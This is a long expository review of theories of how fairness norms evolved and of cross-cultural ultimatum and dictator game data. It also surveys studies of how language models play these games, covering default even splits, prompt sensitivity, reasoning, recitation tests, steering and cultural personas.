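Binmore thinks fairness began with sharing food as a form of insurance. Vampire bats, for example, are likely to die if they go about sixty hours without feeding, and bats that have found blood share it with unrelated roost-mates that have helped them before.

Suppose that each day one of two foragers, at random, brings home four kilograms of food and the other brings home nothing. If the first two kilograms matter more to a hungry person than the next two, both foragers are better off agreeing to share. Neither knows who will be lucky, so neither has a reason to ask for terms that favour the lucky one. *A model of the evolution of equitable offers in n-person dictator games* supports part of this argument. In that model, a dislike of inequality can evolve directly because equal sharing prevents shortages and so helps those who share to reproduce.

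Binmore argues that people later extended this way of thinking from their own possible bad luck to other people's positions. They judge whether a division is fair by imagining that they might turn out to be either person. The philosopher John Rawls used the same thought experiment, called the original position, to work out what a just society would be like.

Imagining yourself as someone else requires a way of comparing your gains with theirs, and Binmore thinks people learn this from those around them. Each person has what he calls a social index, which varies with the culture and the situation. In a fair division, each person's gain is proportional to their index. When two players divide ten coins, the fair offer is five if their indices are equal, but four if local custom gives the proposer an index of 3 and the responder 2. People in two societies could therefore make different offers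 while using the same formula. Binmore compares this to the idea that all languages share a deep structure despite their differences.

The theory predicts that a change in need, ability, effort or social status will shift people's idea of a fair share in the same direction in every well-established society, though by different amounts. For example, people in all of these societies should think a person of high status is entitled to less than a person of low status. The Orma expectation that richer households give more to a *harambee* fits this prediction, if wealth brings status there. People in different countries disagreed about how much more a productive worker deserved, but this would contradict the theory only if greater productivity lowered the fair share somewhere.

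The theory is harder to test with standard ultimatum offers. The Aché and the Hadza both share meat widely, for example, but the Aché offered much more. Binmore notes that foragers will secretly hoard food when they think they won't be caught, which could explain low Hadza offers in an anonymous game but not high Aché ones. Different social indices could explain the gap, but nobody can check this without measuring the indices separately from the offers. Gale and colleagues, including Binmore, had raised the same problem with fairness theories, which can justify almost any outcome if a researcher chooses the right notion of fairness.

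Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, raises a different objection. Binmore assumes that foragers watched one another closely enough to enforce cooperation among selfish people, and Seabright argues that this makes it hard to explain why a sense of justice would have evolved. Binmore's theory suggests an answer, since people who can enforce an agreement still have to choose one. As *Contractualist Moral Cognition* summarises the argument, many social arrangements are both stable and efficient, and fairness helps people choose among them. This answers the objection only if people often faced several workable arrangements and had no easier way to choose, such as copying what they did last time.

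### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

The theories overlap, since a rule that people learned from their group could also be the habit they misapply in a game. But they make different predictions about some comparisons between populations:

| Explanation | Two peoples living under the same conditions | One people living under different conditions | One player works harder for the money |
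|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural evolution | Offers can differ | Offers stay similar at first | The effect depends on local rules |
| Misapplied instincts | Offers are similar | Offers are at least as high in small communities | The worker's fair share rises everywhere, if instincts favour proportional shares |
| Local adjustment | Offers are similar | Offers differ | The effect depends on local conditions |
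| Binmore's shared structure | Offers can differ | Offers can differ | The worker's fair share rises everywhere, but by different amounts |

The Achuar and Quichua games come closest to comparing two peoples under the same conditions, but they took place in one community. Repeating them in a dozen mixed communities would show whether the two peoples differ in general or only in that community. A study of one people living under different conditions would also need several villages under each condition, chosen in advance.

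Recent migrants would provide a better test of whether people follow learned rules or adjust to their surroundings. If migrants have internalised the rules they grew up with, they should keep making similar dictator offers after moving, while their children gradually adopt the local rules. If they adjust to their surroundings, their offers should change as soon as their circumstances do. The resettled families in Zimbabwe resemble this case, but they may have differed from other families before they moved.

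Researchers could also tell some migrants what local responders usually accept. If those migrants then change their ultimatum offers but not their dictator offers, their original ultimatum offers probably depended on what they expected responders to accept.

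## Language models playing the games without an assigned culture

Migrants would be informative because they carry one society's habits into another. Language models, by contrast, have no society of origin and learn from text written by people in many societies. In most experiments so far, researchers have given a model the rules and asked for a decision, without telling it to act as a member of a particular society or choosing a language for its cultural associations.

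### How a text model plays

The researcher sends the model the rules in a written message, called the prompt, and takes the number from the model's text reply. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) told each model that it had 100 points and its partner had none, then asked how many points it would give. Many models also receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that may be as short as "You are a helpful assistant."

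A model computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the model almost always produces the most likely word, while at one it follows the probabilities it computed. Researchers therefore send the same prompt many times, often 100, and study the spread of answers. If a model gives "50" a probability of 90% and "30" a probability of 10%, 100 draws will look much like the offers from a village where 90 people offer half and ten offer 30%.

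Some differences between villagers persist from game to game, whereas the model starts every game with the same odds of giving each answer. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways to interpret variation in a model's answers: as one person's inconsistency or as random draws from a population. Under the first interpretation, a narrow spread of answers is ordinary consistency, but under the second it means that the model represents people badly.

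Nobody pays the model either. A prompt may state that the tokens "have real monetary value", as one in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) does, but the model has nothing to spend them on. Cameron's students refused offers more often when the money was imaginary, but researchers can't make the same comparison with a model because they can't pay it.

A model's offer therefore shows which number its training has made likely after a particular text, but it isn't evidence that the model gave up something it wanted to keep. The likely number is useful to know if someone plans to let the model negotiate for them.

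### Even splits by default

Early experiments found that language models were generous. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 divided money more evenly than people do in the dictator game. It also lists a 2024 comparison with data from 88,595 people, in which OpenAI's chatbots were on average hard to tell from a randomly chosen human, though somewhat more generous.

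Models from 2024 and 2025 gave about half even more reliably. In Li and Shirado's dictator game, GPT-4o gave exactly half in 99 of 100 trials. DeepSeek-V3 gave 49% on average, Gemini 2.0 Flash 47% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41%, compared with a human average of 28%.

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested whether this depended on the wording. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game and sent each one ten times to eight models. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, which could be a currency, litres of water or kilograms of rice. Most models usually split the sum evenly whatever was changed. Models that didn't split it evenly tended to give away more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of it. Only Qwen kept the larger share with any frequency.

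Ultimatum offers vary more from model to model. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) ran Google's small Gemma-7B 100 times at each of several stakes. When they gave the players men's or women's names, the model offered 46 to 48% on average in every pairing. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest test of recent commercial models. It covers 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's models offered between 40 and 50%, and OpenAI's newest offered less. But the most advanced models played each game only once against each scripted opponent, so small differences between them mean little.

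*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve smaller models that anyone can download, most of them in 300 ultimatum games each. On average, seven models offered between 47 and 51%, three offered 20 to 22%, one offered 40% and one offered 60%.

### What models refuse

Models that offer half of the money often accept almost nothing. The clearest example is GPT-4o in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), which gave $50 out of $100 in every dictator game but stated a minimum acceptable offer of $1 in all 100 trials as the responder in the ultimatum game. Gemma-7B also accepted nearly any positive offer, though its smallest stake was two units, so an offer of one unit could be from 10% to half of the money.

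Li and Shirado also asked models for their minimum acceptable offer, using different wording. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 10% and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 9%. The average minimum across the 15 societies in the second round of the cross-cultural project was 18%, with the Samburu at 6% and the Gusii at 38%. The models' minimums were therefore low but within the human range.

Two averages are too little to identify a model with a particular culture, even when they are close to a society's results. GPT-4o's dictator offer of 50% and minimum of 10% are close to those of the Sanquianga fishing communities in Colombia (47% and 12%). DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, offered 28% and set a minimum of 22%. Those figures are close to those of both students in Atlanta (32% and 21%) and Hadza foragers (26% and 25%).

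The smaller models behave less coherently. Bin Tareaf gave them a fixed list of offers from 10 to 50%, because each model would otherwise have faced only the offers it had made as proposer. In the ordinary game, one Qwen model had an acceptance threshold of 25%, two others had 33% and Mistral had 50%. Another Qwen model accepted everything, while Gemma-2 and an older Qwen refused nearly every offer, including equal splits.

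Gemma-2 offers 22% as a proposer but refuses such offers as a responder, so Gemma-2 players would hardly ever reach a deal with each other. Proposers and responders in most human populations would reach deals more often, although half of all possible Maragoli pairings would have ended in a refusal.

### Differences between models, wordings and draws

Average ultimatum offers in the first fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%, while offers from Bin Tareaf's twelve models ranged from 20% to 60%. So the choice of model can matter at least as much as the choice of society, although the models at both extremes were all small.

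We can divide up the variance in Li and Shirado's dictator game results as Henrich and colleagues did for people. Based on the published averages and standard deviations of all eight model versions, differences between models account for about 36% of the variance. Among people, differences between societies accounted for 10.5%. Knowing which model is playing therefore helps predict an offer much more than knowing which society a person comes from.

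*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* compares the spread of answers directly. Its measure is the standard deviation as a fraction of the possible range, averaged over five decisions, including dictator offers, ultimatum offers and minimum acceptable offers:

| Player | Average spread |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.030 |
| GPT-4o | 0.054 |
| Qwen | 0.110 |
| Llama | 0.218 |
| People | 0.231 |

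Only Llama's answers varied about as much from draw to draw as people's answers do from person to person. A 2025 trust-game experiment, *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, likewise found that people's choices had twice the standard deviation of each model's. More capable models also tend to answer more uniformly, according to the literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026).

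Uniform answers can still pass for human ones. GPT-4o passed a statistical version of the Turing test in every game, because the test compares a single answer from a model with a single answer from a person to determine which is more typical of people. A model that always gives a common human answer will do well on such a test, even though it would be very unusual for everyone in a village to give the same answer.

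Rewording the prompt can change a model's answer more than sampling again with the same prompt. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", though both names mean the same currency. Long system prompts written for DeepSeek and Grok made several other models more generous but hardly changed Claude. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, offering 21 options instead of letting the model write any number significantly changed 11 of 20 results.

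Bin Tareaf distinguished changes in content from changes in format, such as presenting the same description of a player as a table instead of a sentence. In two small Qwen models, changing the format alone moved the average ultimatum offer by almost 50 points, more than the gap between the Quichua and the whalers of Lamalera. Several other models didn't change their offers at all. Each of these comparisons used only 100 games, and the models whose offers changed most were among the weakest.

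Changes in wording affect people too, but the two cases aren't quite comparable. Differences in how fieldworkers ran the game changed what players might reasonably think it was about, as when Aché hunters heard it compared to dividing fat. Nobody would expect a villager to raise an offer from nothing to 50% because the instructions came as a table.

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested how well results carry over when the same task is described differently. They wrote many versions of seven tasks, including both games, changing the description but not the payoffs. They used some versions to predict what a model would do for a given set of payoffs, then tested the prediction on a version they had held back. The prediction was often worse than one based on the held-back version itself. A researcher who has measured a model's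 offers under one prompt may therefore know little about its offers under another.

### Models that reason before answering

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they decide. Li and Shirado compared such models with versions that answer at once, running 100 trials of each:

| Developer | Dictator offer without reasoning | Dictator offer with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 50% | 42% |
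| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 47% | 30% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 49% | 28% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 41% | 32% |

Reasoning lowered the average share each model gave. Li and Shirado describe this as greed, but it also brought all four models closer to the human average of 28%. Reasoning also made the answers from OpenAI's and Google's models far more varied. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16% of trials, whereas GPT-4o almost always gave half.

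The pattern of refusals differed between developers. The average minimum acceptable offer fell from 10% to 7% in OpenAI's models and from 9% to 8% in Google's, though neither change was significant at the 5% level. It rose from 10% to 22% in DeepSeek's models, and it also rose in Claude's. In a game that let the model pay to punish someone who had taken from a third player, GPT-4o punished in 98 trials and o1 in 59, but DeepSeek's model with reasoning punished in all 100.

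The paired models may differ in other ways besides whether they reason. Claude is the cleanest comparison because the researchers only switched on its extended thinking. In another test, they had GPT-4o reason in steps before playing a public goods game. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly but 33% of the time after 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one five-step example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". This kind of reasoning may reduce contributions partly by bringing textbook game theory into the text.

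Results from newer models suggest that this effect of reasoning isn't general. Affonso tested two models with and without reasoning in ten cooperation games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% of the time with reasoning and 40% without, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 27% and 29% of the time. None of these were dictator games, but the results contrast with Li and Shirado's experiments, in which reasoning reduced cooperation by an earlier Google model from 96 trials in 100 to three.

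### Are models reciting published experiments?

Both games appear in thousands of papers and textbooks, so a model may offer 50% or refuse an offer of 20% because its training data describes people doing so. Asking the model whether it recognises the game doesn't show whether this is the reason. When Bin Tareaf asked, the answers did not predict how the models played.

A better test changes the game so that the remembered answer loses money. In Bin Tareaf's version, a responder who refuses gets 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A responder who cares about money should refuse anything below 40, while one who repeats the usual human result should refuse only offers below about 30. A model's responses to offers between the two thresholds, such as 33 and 37, show which rule it follows.

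Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, set its acceptance threshold at the level the payoffs required. It was also the only model trained to reason. It refused offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two other models raised their thresholds, one from 25 to 33 and the other from 33 to 40, which Bin Tareaf counts as partial moves toward the required threshold.

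The most suspicious result came from Qwen3-32B, which had no clear threshold in the ordinary game. In the new one, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although refusing those would have earned it more. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a remembered human boundary. It could also be poor arithmetic that happened to produce the same boundary, since the other models' mistakes don't cluster there. One Qwen model's threshold fell from 33 to 10, and three models never showed a usable threshold. One of those three accepted 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

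Failing this test therefore does not prove recitation, because a model can also fail by ignoring the payoffs. The result also does not extend to the strongest models, since all twelve were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The reasoning model's success suggests that models built to work through a problem may respond to the changed rules, but the evidence comes from a single model. When Dong and colleagues changed only the description, they similarly found that the full DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the other models they tried. Telling the others to reason step by step helped on average, but not in every case.

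### Changing a model from the inside

If a model had memorised a separate answer for each game, changing whatever produces its dictator offers should not affect how it plays the ultimatum game. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, made it possible to test this in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They first compared prompts that differed by a single word. The model gave 46% under a neutral prompt, 49% when described as a generous decision maker and 22% when described as a selfish one. These figures are averages of the possible amounts, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, rather than averages over repeated draws.

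The researchers then used a tool that separates the model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They picked the 2,048 features that differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. When they kept the generous prompt but set the features most active in reasoning tasks to their values under the selfish one, giving fell by about ten points. Doing the same with a random set of the remaining features lowered it by less than one point.

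Finally, they combined the differences into a single adjustment and applied it to other games under neutral prompts. Adjusting the model toward generosity raised its ultimatum offers, and reversing the adjustment lowered them. The same adjustment barely changed its answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just making every number larger. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms in both games, although it could still have learned them from text about experiments.

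The adjustment also raised the minimum offer the model would accept as a responder. This fits a push towards equal shares better than generosity, because a generous responder has no reason to demand more. Some of the features the researchers identified also promote words such as "split" and "equal".

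## Whether language models inherit one fairness convention

If a model leans towards words such as "split" and "equal", it presumably learned to do so from people. One could argue that every model trained on human writing should learn the same thing:

1. Human writing carries a convention for dividing things fairly.
2. That convention is the same in every population.
3. Training on human writing passes the convention on to a model.
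4. So models trained on human writing share one fairness convention.

The first premise is only partly true, because writing records what people say about sharing but not always what they do. Tsimane villagers in Chacal gave less than the share they called correct, and Derung farmers usually split a harvest without discussing it. Much of the text available to a model about such places also comes from outsiders, including the anthropologists who ran the games.

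The field experiments contradict the second premise, since both offers and minimum acceptable offers differed widely between societies.

Offers can differ as much between models as between societies, which is hard to explain with the third premise because developers probably train their models on many of the same web pages and books. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave more than people did in the dictator game, but only Qwen offered more than people did in the ultimatum game. Every model except DeepSeek was willing to accept lower offers than people were.

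### One region's convention

Most of the text that developers can collect comes from industrial societies, where average ultimatum offers are usually between 40% and 50%. Language models could therefore converge on the fairness convention of those societies, even though humanity has many.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case that models resemble some populations more than others. They gave OpenAI's GPT the questions of the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as trust, religion and politics. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

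The researchers also calculated how closely GPT's answers tracked each nation's averages. The match was weaker for nations more culturally distant from the United States (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations). They summed this up as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", where WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

The study is dated, since it tested one company's model in 2023, but later work is consistent with its findings. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed models on a map that arranges countries by their answers to values surveys. When the models were asked to answer as a "typical person", their answers fell among those of Catholic Europe.

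Neither study included the ultimatum or dictator game, and survey measures of culture have mostly failed to predict how people play the ultimatum game. Atari and colleagues also found that GPT was an outlier among human populations on two of the survey's main dimensions, so it can be closest to Americans without being like them.

GPT-4o nearly always gives half in the dictator game, much more than the average Westerner does, and it accepts tiny ultimatum offers that Western responders usually refuse. If it had inherited Western behaviour, we would expect it to give less and to refuse tiny offers more often.

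The model's dictator offers match what Westerners say is right. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) found in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* that people in Britain rate an equal split as the most appropriate choice in the dictator game. A model may have learned this from text, where people praise fair shares more often than they admit keeping the money. It may also have learned it later from people who rated its answers.

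### Text or ratings

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further, usually on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. If raters prefer answers that sound fair, this second stage could push a model towards equal splits, whatever the text used in the first stage contained.

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with versions that had gone through the second stage. They showed the models games that people had played and recorded the probability each model gave to the person's possible choices. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value every round, and the models predicted whether a person would accept.

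The base models predicted people's behaviour better than the further-trained models in 213 of 235 valid comparisons across four kinds of repeated game, including 75 of 79 in the bargaining game. The further-trained models did better on simple one-shot games, by about four to one, and in the first round of the repeated games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the further training moves models away from how people behave and towards "normative" behaviour.

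That word covers both what people approve of and the best strategy in game theory. These are nearly opposites in the ultimatum game, where people approve of offering half but the best strategy in theory is to offer almost nothing. So the study shows that later training changes what models expect of people, but it doesn't show whether that training raises or lowers the models' own offers.

Later training also affects models differently. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) uses scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with somebody's personal preference. In one, a visitor from Niger has eaten at an American restaurant and can either tip 15 to 20% or round the bill to the nearest dollar. After further training, Llama favoured personal preferences much more often than its base version did, and Qwen did so slightly more often. DeepSeek and Mistral favoured the custom more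 often than their base versions did.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that later training can set a model's default. It trained a "rational" and a "moral" version of GPT-4o, which then played economic games in substantially different ways, although both had learned from the same original text. However, the training examples were chosen to fit an economic theory, so the experiment does not show how ordinary raters have influenced models' defaults.

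If ratings do matter, so does the choice of raters. In preparatory work for a survey of 3,000 people in each of five countries, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that people's preferences among model answers varied most on the same two dimensions that researchers use to map national values. A company that hired its raters in India might end up with a different model than if it hired them in France.

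The even split seems more likely to come from training on ratings, or other later training, than from text alone. Such training would explain why a model gives more than the people whose writing it learned from. It could also explain why GPT-4o gives half but accepts almost anything, which is poor bargaining but agreeable behaviour in an assistant. This is still a guess, because none of these studies compared a model's ultimatum or dictator offers before and after training on ratings.

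### Describing, imitating and following a norm

A model's default offer doesn't show everything it has learned. A model might be able to describe how the Hadza share meat, or play as a Hadza forager when asked, and still split everything equally by default. Describing a norm, imitating it on request and following it unprompted are different abilities, and success at one is weak evidence of the others.

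*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) is the most ambitious test of imitation. The researchers simulated members of six societies, five of which had played the ultimatum game in field studies. For each society, a program collected text from the results of a Google search and had a model condense it into a cultural profile. The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 the profile and told it to answer as a representative member of the "tribe".

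Most of the sources were by Western writers. Those on the Hadza included Wikipedia, a National Geographic encyclopedia and a blog post calling the Hadza lifestyle "Depression-Proof".

The synthetic players divided $10, described as a day's pay. The researchers asked about every offer from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, 100 times each, and the model answered yes or no. A synthetic proposer could therefore agree to several different offers. The table compares the results with the field data. The synthetic averages weight each offer by how often the model agreed to make it, a calculation based on the published counts:

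| Society | Real average offer | Synthetic average offer | Real refusals of offers of 20% or less | Synthetic refusals of a 20% offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 48% | 55% | 0 of 2 | 71 of 100 |
| Orma | 44% | 58% | none to refuse | 74 of 100 |
| Tsimane | 37% | 56% | 0 of 5 | 63 of 100 |
| Hadza | 33% | 55% | 9 of 21 | 86 of 100 |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 57% | 1 of 10 | 58 of 100 |

The real averages span 22 percentage points and the synthetic ones about four. In nearly every group, synthetic proposers agreed most often to an offer of 60%. The synthetic Machiguenga agreed to it at the highest rate, 75 times in 100, although the real Machiguenga made the lowest offers of the five groups.

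Synthetic responders rejected offers far too often. The real Aché rejected none of 51 offers, but the synthetic Aché rejected even an equal split 39 times in 100.

The dictator results are harder to interpret because the synthetic players rejected almost every proposal. They never agreed to an equal split more than four times in 100, and the synthetic Aché agreed to 13 of 1,100 proposed gifts of all sizes, including gifts of nothing. A real dictator has to choose an amount, so these answers don't show what a player would give. The wording may explain the refusals. Players were asked whether they accepted an experimenter's proposal to give "at most" a certain sum, and someone who wanted to give more could reasonably have said no.

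González Bonorino and colleagues emphasise that the synthetic groups differed significantly and resembled the real societies in some ways. Synthetic Machiguenga and Tsimane dictators agreed to give nothing about 20% of the time, compared with 3% for the Aché, which fits anthropologists' accounts of how far each people cooperates beyond the family. The synthetic Hadza also refused low offers more often than the synthetic Machiguenga, as in the field. The paper's text also reports a significant difference between the Hadza and the Tsimane, but its table of comparisons shows no significant difference (p = 0.21).

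The players' explanations suggest one reason for the failures. A synthetic Hadza responder refused an offer of 60%, explaining that taking more than the proposer would go against the group's egalitarian values. That description of the Hadza is accurate but incomplete, because the real Hadza also bargain hard. A model can't determine from a general account of a people's values what they would do with an anonymous partner's money.

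GPT-3.5 is old and weak by current standards. The researchers found comparable results with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as players, but these models are also old. A current model might imitate the five societies much better, but it would then be harder to tell whether it was predicting their play or reproducing published results from its training data.

GPT-3.5 could also have learned the field results in training, since they had been in print for about two decades, and a web search for the Hadza or the Machiguenga might have returned them. A revised version of the study, *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, by González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, acknowledges that it doesn't meet the usual standard for such tests, which requires that the results not be in the model's training data. Accurate recall can't explain the synthetic Machiguenga's offers, because a model repeating the published figures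 would have offered about a quarter of the stake, but it could explain why the synthetic Hadza were more willing to refuse offers.

The revised version recommends running the game with synthetic players before running it in the field. The sixth society, the Yanomami of the Amazon, would be a good candidate because the researchers found no published games with them. The synthetic Yanomami rarely agreed to make an offer, whatever its size, and refused low offers about 91% of the time.

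### National personas

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* found that naming a country in the prompt moved a model's survey answers towards that country's, but consistently not far enough. If the same happened in ultimatum and dictator games, models playing as people from different countries would differ less from each other than the real populations do.

A country label also hides most of the variation that the field experiments found, because people in the same village make very different offers. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) tried to restore it by building 1,000 players for the ultimatum game, each with the age, gender, country and 21 measured economic traits of one real person. This is a better way to build a varied population than giving every player the same country label. However, those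 traits may already describe how generous the person is, so a good match with human play wouldn't show that the model had learned anything about the person's country.

Borah and colleagues compared language models with people in five countries, using scenarios about local customs. Models could match the majority's choice, but the highest correlation between a model's spread of answers and people's was only 0.24. People agreed least when they judged their own country. A model that attributes the same opinion to everyone in a country may therefore be most convincing to people from elsewhere.

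### Changing the language

Prompting a model in different languages could show whether it follows local norms without being asked to imitate anyone. If bargaining habits in Punjabi text differ from those in English text, a model might bargain differently in Punjabi.

In *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic played an ultimatum game against one another, with 360 games in each language. The players could exchange several messages, which made the game closer to haggling than to the standard version.

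| Language | Average first offer | Standard deviation | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43% | 11 points | 93% |
| Hindi | 45% | 14 points | 88% |
| Gujarati | 43% | 14 points | 84% |
| Punjabi | 38% | 15 points | 87% |

Offers in Punjabi were significantly lower than those in the other three languages and remained the lowest when the researchers reworded the instructions or wrote them in Punjabi script. Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English.

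The comparison with English is imperfect because the prompts differed. In the other languages, the prompt told each model to speak and bargain only in that language and to "negotiate accordingly", while the English games had no such instruction. The seven-point gap between Hindi and Punjabi avoids this problem, but the study had no human players, so nobody knows whether Punjabi speakers also offer less than Hindi speakers. Offers also varied more in all three Indian languages than in English, possibly because the models were less reliable in languages for which they had less training text.

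Studies of other games report similar effects and have similar problems. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models contributing to a common pot often stopped cooperating sooner in Vietnamese than in English, but each model played only six to ten times per condition. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) also found large differences between languages, but does not interpret them as cultural because the wording of the prompts differed along with the language.

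Even a clean result would be hard to link to a single society, because different societies can share a language. People speak Punjabi in both India and Pakistan, and Spanish in both Madrid and the Peruvian towns where some Machiguenga trade. The Hadza, the Au and the Tsimane have written so little in their own languages that a model could hardly learn their norms from those texts.

A model can also know a norm without following it. Borah and colleagues stated the local custom in every scenario, so the models didn't need to recall it. Mistral followed the custom almost every time, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it, while Llama often favored a personal preference over the custom. Whether a model follows a local fairness norm may depend more on its general tendency to favor custom or personal preference than on what it learned about the place in training.

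### What people expect of a model acting for them

The argument about inheritance also depends on the norm for people being the right norm for a model. Niszczota and Antoniou tested this with representative samples of 1,153 people in Britain and 1,505 in the United States. Participants rated how appropriate each possible decision was. They could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so they had reason to report what they thought others believed, which is close to what a norm is.

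The British participants rated ways of dividing £10 in the dictator game. Some read that a person had made the decision, and others read that the person had delegated it to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice. But participants rated every gift from £0 to £7 as less appropriate when a model had chosen it. The equal split's rating was about 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to 1.

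In the ultimatum game, the Americans considered it more appropriate overall to refuse a model's offer than a person's. The difference was statistically significant only for offers above half, so it doesn't show that people would punish a model more for being stingy. Perhaps an unusually generous offer seems more suspicious from a machine, as it did to some of the students in Chengdu. When a model refused on somebody's behalf, participants judged it no differently overall from a person.

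A fairness norm includes what other people expect, so a model that copied human offers perfectly could still break the norm if people expect something different from a model. The problem is modest in Britain, where half is the best choice for a person or a model, but it could be larger elsewhere. Nobody has asked the Sursurunga whether accepting an offer of 80% from a machine is as shameful as accepting it from a person, or the Ju/'hoansi whether a model should give an unnamed neighbour more than a dollar.

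### What a direct test would need

To separate the influence of text from that of ratings, researchers would have to vary both. They could train otherwise identical small models on text from different regions, then train copies of each on ratings from people in different countries. Models should differ by the region of their training text, regardless of rater, if text sets the default, whereas models with the same raters should converge if ratings set it. Testing the base models would measure how strong the preference for equal splits was before training on ratings.

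Each model would need to play the dictator game and both roles in the ultimatum game, because an offer of half means something different when the player making it would accept 1%. Researchers would also have to use many wordings and formats.

The human data would have to be new. Fieldworkers could choose populations with no published game results and record the models' predictions before running the experiments. They should also ask players what they expect of one another.

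For each population, researchers could then ask a model what people there usually offer, have it play as one of them, and have it divide money for a user whose messages show where they live but contain nothing about local custom. Researchers could also ask the same villagers what they would want a model to offer on their behalf.
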